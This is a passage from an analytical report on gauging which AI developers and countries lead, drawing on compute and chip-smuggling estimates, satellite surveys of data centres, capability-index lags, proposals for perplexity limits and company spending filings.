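OpenAI's median is 10% higher than Google DeepMind's, but their intervals overlap heavily. The chance that OpenAI was really ahead can be worked out by assuming that the errors are independent and lognormal, which means that the logarithm of each estimate follows a bell curve. A bell curve's 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the calculation runs:

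- Gap between the medians: ln(1,743 ÷ 1,583) = 0.096
- Standard deviation for OpenAI: ln(2,185 ÷ 1,251) ÷ 3.29 = 0.170
- Standard deviation for DeepMind: ln(2,549 ÷ 1,008) ÷ 3.29 = 0.282
- Standard deviation of the gap: √(0.170² + 0.282²) = 0.329

The gap is therefore 0.096 ÷ 0.329 = 0.29 standard deviations above zero, which corresponds to a probability of about 62% that OpenAI was ahead.

The errors in the two estimates probably aren't fully independent. Both estimates depend on Nvidia's sales and on how long chips take to install, so a mistake about sales or installation time could push both in the same direction. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would raise the probability to about 65%. Most of the uncertainty comes from how Google divides its chips internally, which better sales data would not resolve.

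The same calculation gives a 92% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money by then.

If the next release ranked DeepMind first, the change might reflect a new guess about how Google divides its compute internally rather than a change in its data centres. By median estimate, DeepMind was already ahead at the end of 2024, with 420,000 H100e to OpenAI's 386,000. It may be more useful to watch how much compute Google could reallocate. Google had 3.4 million H100e running, about twice OpenAI's total. It rents many of them to outside customers, including Anthropic, so a refusal to renew those contracts would be stronger evidence of a coming lead than a small change in the ranking.

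### How much does each country have?

Customs records and domestic production figures give a rough picture of where AI chips have gone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

The location of computing power doesn't reliably show who controls it, especially in that last group. Nvidia attributes around 15% of its 2025 AI sales to "sovereign AI", its term for projects supported by governments outside the United States, but companies seem to own most of these projects. Malaysia has one of the five largest known AI data centres by power, and the data centre's customers could be from anywhere. American hyperscalers also own many chips abroad.

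China's share depends even more on which chips are counted. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 H100e by then, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e.

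| What counts as Chinese compute | Estimate (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made in China | About 1.1 million | Just over 5% |
| Those chips plus smuggled ones | About 1.8 million | 9% (7–14%) |
| ChinaTalk's total, including rented foreign capacity | 2.8 million | 14% (9–24%) |

Epoch estimated the smuggling in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100e were smuggled, and scaled that figure up to account for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the likely sales of each, which gave a median of about 700,000. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because some of the same cases appear in both.

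Trade statistics offer some evidence of chip smuggling into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, but Epoch considers this one consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Rented chips are hard to assign to a single country. As of April 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries, subject to some screening. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese developer rents from an American company could reasonably count as Malaysian, Chinese or American. Adding the share of chips China uses to the share America owns would count some chips twice.

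Even the top of ChinaTalk's range is about a third of the American share, so this uncertainty doesn't threaten the American lead in quantity. It matters more for judging trends. A rise in China's estimated share from 5% to 9% could mean rapid growth or that estimates had started to include smuggled chips.

### Finding and measuring data centres

Satellite images provide a check that doesn't depend on company accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a public database of large AI sites, which now covers 96 of them. Epoch learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other databases and its own earlier research. After *The New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the area for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched those at a known Amazon site in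 Indiana. A search for one of Meta's data centres turned up others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse with three additions: large cooling units with fans, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation. The cooling is especially useful, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans, then uses the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat they can remove:

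Power available to the computers = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The cooling water flow given in a permit implies about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates are less exact. The cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch had for comparison, though Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same data. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one cooling system for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch first estimated a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled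 condensers for cooling towers.

Permits help catch such mistakes. American data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their generators, and the application often lists the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Epoch estimated the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, by comparing six sources, including cooling equipment, gas turbines, substations and reports of the chips inside. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

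Power then has to be turned into compute, which requires knowing the chips. When nobody has disclosed them, Epoch assumes that a site holds whatever its owner was buying about three months before it opened. The choice makes a large difference:

| Site | Power for computers (megawatts) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX), Tennessee | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
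| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic), Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Horinger (Huawei), Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |

New Carlisle has the most power of any known site, but Colossus 2 has the most compute. The Horinger estimates, from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, suggest that estimating Chinese sites' compute from their electricity alone, using Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, would overstate it by a factor of about two and a half.

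### How much warning does construction give?

Unlike chip figures, which describe the past, data centres under construction give some indication of future computing capacity. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), sites in Epoch's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Some of the largest have gone from empty land to working computers in under two years. Free satellite images show land being cleared and roofs going on, so outsiders could often have a year's notice of a big increase in capacity.

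Outsiders would have less notice of who will benefit from a new site's computing power. Developers can sign a lease shortly before a site opens, or after, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Schedules also slip, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

A data center's planned size can also be misleading. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record grows roughly elevenfold in two years, so a project that would break it today might be unremarkable by the time it opens.

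Epoch's database covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, at 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, but its 90% interval ran from 30% to 79%, so the two-point rise is weak evidence that coverage improved. Epoch calculates these shares using a global total that is also an estimate, based on chip sales.

Large American sites are the best covered. Sites under 100 megawatts attract less attention, although together they could hold a lot of compute. Outside the United States, planning documents are often harder to find. The US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data to compare countries and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. It left China out of its chart of planned growth because there was too little information.

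This is a problem for anyone watching for instability, because the comparison between the United States and China matters most. Better coverage of China would also make its capacity appear to grow, even if it had built nothing new. To tell new construction from newly discovered sites, an observer would have to use old images to date each site found. Epoch's construction timelines make this possible for the sites it covers.

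### Would anyone notice an undeclared project?

The 46% coverage figure doesn't measure the chance of noticing a secret data centre. Epoch's researchers start from announcements and news and look for the largest sites first, so a missing site may be one they haven't reached yet. Most of the owners whose sites they have found in images weren't hiding them, so these finds are weak evidence that the researchers could spot a site a government wanted to keep secret.

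Chip smuggling is a closer comparison, since smugglers try to avoid attention. To estimate how much compute had been diverted to China, Epoch assumed that journalists and authorities had detected about 25% of it, with a range from 10% to 80%. Epoch based this assumption on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and nobody knows whether undeclared AI projects are detected at similar rates.

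By Epoch's median estimate, the compute smuggled into China is about as much as SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025, and publicly alleged cases account for less than half of it. So enough chips for a frontier developer may have entered China against American rules, many of them without any public trace. They seem to have gone to many buyers, though, and a single project that gathered them all would be easier to notice.

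A project's size gives outsiders their best chance of detecting it. A Chinese data centre as large as Colossus 2 would need about 1.1 million H100e, over 60% of all the compute in China by the estimates above, including smuggled chips. Other Chinese developers would run short of compute, and their customers would probably notice. A project the size of Horinger would need less than 5%, which is well within the margin of error of every figure in this section. As China gets more chips, a project must be larger to stand out, so one that would be noticeable today could be much easier to miss in two years.

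A site like Colossus 2 would account for only about 8% of US compute at the end of 2025, so it would be hard to detect from chip totals. Outsiders would be more likely to learn of it from permits, neighbours or local reporters.

A secret project might not need a new building. The company coup described earlier begins with an executive giving new instructions to AI systems that the company already runs, which would not change the cooling towers visible in satellite images. Even when Epoch knows a data centre's size well, it often can't tell who uses it, let alone what they are training there.

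## What do model releases show about who is ahead?

Model releases show some of what a developer has built, while chip counts show what it could build. Anyone with access to a released model can test it, but the results are hard to compare because developers choose which tests to report, two models may have no tests in common, and a test stops being informative once every leading model gets nearly full marks.

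### Putting many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by borrowing a technique from education. Examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers, as long as enough pupils sat more than one. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index treats each AI model as a pupil and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as an exam paper. Every model has a capability C. Every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

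expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the benchmark results. Suppose α is 0.1 and two models have capabilities (C) of 150 and 158. They would score about 27% and 45% on a benchmark of difficulty (D) 160, but 98% and 99% on one of difficulty 110. Someone who looked only at the easier benchmark would not guess that one model was much better.

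The index's units are arbitrary, with Epoch setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. METR, which tests how well AI works without supervision, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. If the relationship still holds, a model 8 points ahead of another can handle tasks about three times as long.

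Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change long after its release. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in data from late May 2026 and 161.7 in data from September. That increase equals about two months of progress at the recent pace.

### Turning a score gap into months

Dividing a gap in scores by the yearly rise in the best score gives the lag in years, but the rate of that rise has changed. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

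| Pace of the frontier (points a year) | What a gap of 8 points means |
|---|---|
| 6 | 16 months |
| 14 | 6.9 months |
| 15 | 6.4 months |
| 24 | 4 months |

From January to May 2026, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by an average of eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI reports this as a lag of about four months. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of reruns of the index on resampled data. If the open model must actually have the higher score, the lag becomes six months, which is close to the result of dividing the eight-point gap by the frontier's rate of progress. The frontier was advancing more slowly than the 24 points a year that an eight-point gap and a four-month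 lag would suggest.

The same models can be "four months behind" or "more than six months behind", depending on how the lag is measured. A warning threshold set in months should therefore specify the method of measurement.

The gap in points can also grow while the lag in months stays the same or shrinks. If progress doubled in speed and followers stayed six months behind, the gap in points would double. The lag in months is a better guide to how long a lead will last than the gap in points, which better indicates what the leader could do with that lead.

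### Companies and countries

Epoch's September data cover releases up to 13 August 2026. The last column below divides each gap by 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | Under 1 month |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 months |
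| Google DeepMind (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 months |
| SpaceXAI (US) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 months |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 months |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 months |

The order of the top two means little, because their 90% intervals overlap almost completely. Google's position is probably too low, since its best entry comes from its smaller, cheaper Flash line. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since August.

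Much of the American lead belongs to two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three American developers were roughly level with the Chinese ones, even though Google DeepMind alone probably had about as much compute as all of China. The American lead of four or five months that people cite is the gap between Moonshot and the two leading companies. If those two stopped releasing models, the measured American lead would soon disappear.

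The lag also changes sharply when a new model is released. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, at a level that American developers had passed seven months earlier. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. After such a release, the lag grows by a day each day until a Chinese developer releases a better model. A measurement taken just before a big release will look misleadingly alarming or reassuring, so Epoch averages the lag over many days.

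### DeepSeek-R1 and the limits of counting chips

The smallest lag came much earlier, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, only 34 days after OpenAI's o1 had first passed the same score. This surprised many people who judged China's prospects by its chips. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, with about a sixth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4. Investors were surprised too, and a week after the release Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day.

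R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, which DeepSeek had released 25 days before. Ordinary models at the time were taking more than a year to improve that much. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training process rewards correct answers. This took far less compute than training a much larger model would have.

People who followed model releases had a better chance of anticipating DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that reasoning produced a large jump in performance, and DeepSeek's V3 was only 2 points behind the best American model without reasoning. V3's release would have given them less than a month's notice that DeepSeek had a strong enough base model to try adding reasoning.

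R1 was poor evidence that China was about to take the lead, though. A year and a half later, Kimi K3 was further behind at its release than R1 had been.

### Why a gap can shrink on one measure and grow on another

Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, makes the leading countries look very close. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, so the gap converts into a win rate:

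1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.556

If ties are excluded, people would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Few users would notice that difference without keeping count. But many everyday questions are easy for both models, so a small gap on those could hide a large gap on harder tasks, such as designing a chip or breaking into a network.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that this is more than a problem with one website. They compare a leading developer that spends exponentially more on compute each year with a follower whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so the leader's effective compute grows by a factor b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a. If P is the performance that a given amount of compute buys and both start with C₀, the gap after t years is:

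P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

When P has a ceiling, such as 100% on a test, both developers approach it and the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero. When P is the logarithm of compute, the gap is t(log b − log a), which grows every year. The gap also shrinks to zero for some measures without a ceiling, but under mild conditions, this happens only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

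Two such measures can describe the same models. Suppose a task consists of separate steps, and one mistake ruins it.

| | Mistakes per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader now | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Follower now | 2% | 81.7% | 34 steps |
| Leader later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Follower later | 0.3% | 97.0% | 231 steps |

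The gap falls from 8.7 percentage points to 2 on the short task, but rises from 35 steps to 462 when measured by the length of task each model can manage. The ECI behaves more like the second measure, because capability on such a scale rises roughly with the logarithm of compute.

The right measure to watch depends on the danger. Once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. A measure with a ceiling is reasonable there, and the concern is how many other developers will reach it. In a contest between attackers and defenders, the side with the better model may keep winning however good both models become. Fogelson and colleagues make the same distinction for export controls, which would only delay a rival in reaching the first kind of capability but could keep it behind indefinitely in the second.

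The result concerns the long run. On measures where followers eventually catch up, the gap usually widens first, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether that phase lasts two years or twenty. The model also assumes that better methods spread to everyone. Followers would catch up more slowly if leading developers kept their best methods secret.

### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

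Hacking ability matters for conflict and concentration, and several groups have measured it separately. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests.

Government testers got similar results for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found it about as good as a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American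 models.

A single benchmark can give a very different result from broader tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn flaws into working attacks. Z.ai ran the comparison itself, so it had some choice over what to show. Based on CyberGym alone, China would appear to have overtaken the United States, but the broader tests put GLM-5.3 half a year behind.

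After a new closed model is released, defenders have roughly that half-year to fix the weaknesses it can exploit before anyone can download a model with similar skills. Any shortening of that period is worth watching, even if nothing changes among the leading developers.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these gaps are between models that outsiders can use. Epoch AI thinks they probably understate how far open models trail closed ones, because leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones.

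Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic measured it on an internal version of the ECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the company's graph that Mythos Preview scored about 161 and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored about 153. At the previous pace, an 8-point gain would have taken about six months. The eight months in the title come from a higher estimate, based on trend lines that Anthropic fitted to its own scores. Because the steeper trend depends mainly on one new model, it is weak evidence of a lasting change.

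Epoch's public index didn't show the jump that spring. Anthropic's next general release, Claude Opus 4.7, scored one point higher than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview doesn't appear in the September data because Epoch includes only models with enough public test results. Anthropic's public score didn't rise sharply until 9 June, when the company released Claude Fable 5.

Model releases may soon become a worse guide to who is ahead. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If Anthropic's research continued at its usual pace, six months without a release would hide about 7 points of progress, nearly as much as the gap between closed and open models early in the year. The figure could be smaller because Anthropic has also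 delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

If the leaders paused their releases, their followers would seem to catch up. Axios noted in August that some American developers were slowing their releases over security while Chinese developers continued theirs. If that continues, the measured gap between the two countries will narrow whether or not the real gap does. A narrowing gap should count as evidence of catching up only if the leaders are still releasing their best models.

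### When silence is evidence

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred from a lack of published papers that American and British physicists were secretly trying to build a nuclear bomb. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. While serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and saw that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. He wrote to Stalin in April. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so his letter was only one reason for the bomb programme that followed.

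The silence about fission was informative because it was unusual. Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and scientists at many universities stopped publishing on it at about the same time, with no commercial reason to do so. But AI companies keep secrets constantly, so few people would take a missing figure as a sign of a secret breakthrough. Epoch's data from May 2026, for example, include an estimate of the computation used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

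If nine in ten companies would keep quiet about their methods even without a breakthrough to hide, silence from one of them can multiply the odds of a hidden breakthrough by at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. That factor could be as high as 20 when a research field goes quiet, if only one field in twenty would do so without a breakthrough to hide.

Changes in habit are more informative than secrecy itself. Changes worth investigating would include a developer no longer publishing a measurement it had always published, a dozen specialists in one subject disappearing from conferences within a few months, or an open-weight developer starting to withhold its weights. Z.ai, for example, at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, though by October Epoch was counting it as an open-weight model. Each of these changes could still have an ordinary explanation, such as new legal advice.

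### How much AI research is AI doing?

If AI systems did most of a developer's research, the developer's lead could grow quickly, starting inside the company before any release. The plot by a chief executive described earlier also begins this way. The share of AI research done by AI is therefore one of the few indicators that could change well before a gap between models appears.

Model releases show outsiders very little about who is ahead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the newest models. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon, the length of tasks it can manage, was at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tests can measure.

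Some internal figures do become public. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in six months. But usage doesn't show how much researchers benefit from the agents, because a researcher who pays nothing for an agent may well use it for unimportant work.

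The evidence would be more convincing if a company's AI use rose while it needed fewer people to make the same progress. Epoch keeps a daily archive of job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic, which might show a fall in research hiring, though a shortage of money or office space could also cause one.

Anthropic has published a report on the risks of automated AI research, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relies substantially on evidence the public can't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Such access lets a trusted outsider check a company's reasoning, but everyone else has to rely on the outsider's judgement.

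Another approach is to wait for faster research to produce better models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the method behind the ECI, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations, but this could take months. In June 2026, Epoch's 90% range for the next frontier model extended about 5 points above the trend line. If the pace had doubled that month, from 14 points a year to 28, a typical new frontier model would not have scored above the range until November.

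### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

OpenAI has suggested a measurement that developers can make before a model is ready for release. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in vast amounts of text. The developer then tests it on text it hasn't seen. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values mean better predictions. For example, a model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, and a perplexity of 8.

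In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published these figures for the company's models, although he recognised that they would help competitors see where it stood. He thinks most of what modern AI can do comes from this simple process of prediction, with other techniques mainly putting it to use. He proposes that developers adopt common limits on perplexity and other measures. No developer would cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

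The figures look like a strong warning signal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Perplexity had been improving by about 2% a year, and has since improved at a rate of about 14% a year. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased internal model, which *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as a further step beyond GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest public model.

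Epoch's index showed no such acceleration in the first half of the year. Claude Fable 5 scored within a point of the existing trend. One possible reason is that OpenAI released the models with the largest improvements in loss later. The reported acceleration could also be partly an error, since OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, all from its own code. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible.

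Tracking perplexity would also have missed most of the progress of the previous three years. Perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, as Mowshowitz points out, while the ECI score rose by about 27 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which also made R1 a surprise.

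In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also objects to using perplexity as a limit, first because it leaves out much of what makes a model capable. He considers it an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve in reply to OpenAI, but he thinks developers could easily game a limit based on it. They might, for instance, stop pretraining just short of the limit and do the rest of the training in later stages. He also worries that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

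In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying models had equal perplexity. Their ECI scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which he doesn't assume, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Developers who couldn't improve pretraining would also have more reason to improve everything else.

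For now, perplexity can't show which company is ahead, because developers test on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a model that uses them can get a worse perplexity without being any worse at prediction. Measuring loss per character would correct for the difference in tokens. Developers would also have to use the same test text, and an outside body would have to keep it secret, because a model that had seen the text in training would score far too well.

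## What do investment and company ownership show?

Contracts for chips and buildings are an earlier sign of who will be able to build the next AI models than test results or perplexity, which measure existing models. Companies listed on American stock exchanges publish what they spend each quarter and much of what they have committed to spend later. Unlike satellite images and benchmarks, company filings also show who can vote on how a developer is run.

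### From a signed contract to a working computer

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later, such as servers, a building or a minimum amount of electricity. As Sean (2026) explains in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, it stays off the buyer's balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported these amounts at 30 September 2026:

| Stage | Amount |
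|---|---|
| Promised for future purchases | $924 billion |
| Spent on buildings and equipment since January | $132 billion |
| Bought but not yet in service | $145 billion |
| Depreciation charged since January | $22 billion |

Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its useful life and starts only when the asset is ready for use, so it is a late sign of new capacity. Spending commitments come much earlier. Alphabet expects to pay $213 billion of its commitments within a year, and its contracts for chips and other equipment run until 2032. Meta expects to pay 37% of its commitments by the end of 2027.

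The largest technology companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to AI hardware and memory by August 2026, including $811 billion from Google, according to *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026). *AI基建竞赛持续升温* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, uses a wider count that includes leases and puts the total at nearly $2.4 trillion for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon alone. Alphabet's total had grown more than ninefold in a year.

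These totals are rough because each company counts differently. Microsoft's latest quarterly report gives no total at all.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet begun | Contracts whose price or volume can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924 billion | $131 billion | Long-term ones counted at their maximum |
| Meta | $455 billion | $356 billion | Counted at their minimum |
| Amazon | $254 billion | $165 billion | Counted at their minimum |

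Accounting therefore explains part of Alphabet's large lead. The figures also include things that have little to do with AI, such as Meta's consumer gadgets and Amazon's rights to films and other content. Comparing each company with its own past is safer than comparing it with its rivals.

### Record spending and less spare cash

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They have also raised their plans for the whole year:

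| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

A company can lower its spending plan without wanting less computing power. Microsoft cut $5 billion from its plan in October because other companies were late delivering capacity.

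Chinese companies spend much less. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that nine cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. The nine are the four above, Oracle, and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. If TrendForce's figures for the first four match those companies' own plans, Oracle and the four Chinese companies together account for less than a quarter of the 2026 total.

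The American companies are running short of spare cash. The four largest buyers' combined free cash flow, which is the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of the cash its business brought in. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of debt (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The more these companies rely on investors, the less certain they are to carry out plans for 2028 or 2029.

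### What developers can afford

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion of it. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The company's part of the sale was worth about $79 billion before fees, at the price it announced (Anthropic, 2026).

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. At the third-quarter rate, $210 billion would pay for about five years of compute. If spending kept quadrupling each year, the money would last about a year and a half, not counting revenue from customers.

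Anthropic has also committed to spend far more money than it has. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports commitments and leases of about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The gap in what they can spend is smaller, because companies like Alibaba and Tencent can fund AI from their other businesses. Revenue would also have been a poor guide to model quality, since Chinese models trailed the American leaders by only four or five months in August. It will probably matter more over the next few years, because developers will have to pay for much larger data centres.

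A company must publish a document called a prospectus before selling shares. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so this warning carries more weight than a remark in an interview. But lawyers also tend to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

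### Concentration, competition or overbuilding?

Rising investment could mean that a few developers are pulling ahead, that more developers are competing, or that companies are building more than anyone will use. To tell which, an observer would need to know who uses the new computers once they are running.

| Explanation | Who uses the new capacity | Rental prices |
|---|---|---|
| Growing concentration | One or two developers take most of it | High while demand exceeds supply |
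| Wider competition | Many developers' use grows at similar rates | High while demand exceeds supply |
| Overbuilding | Much of it stands idle | Falling |

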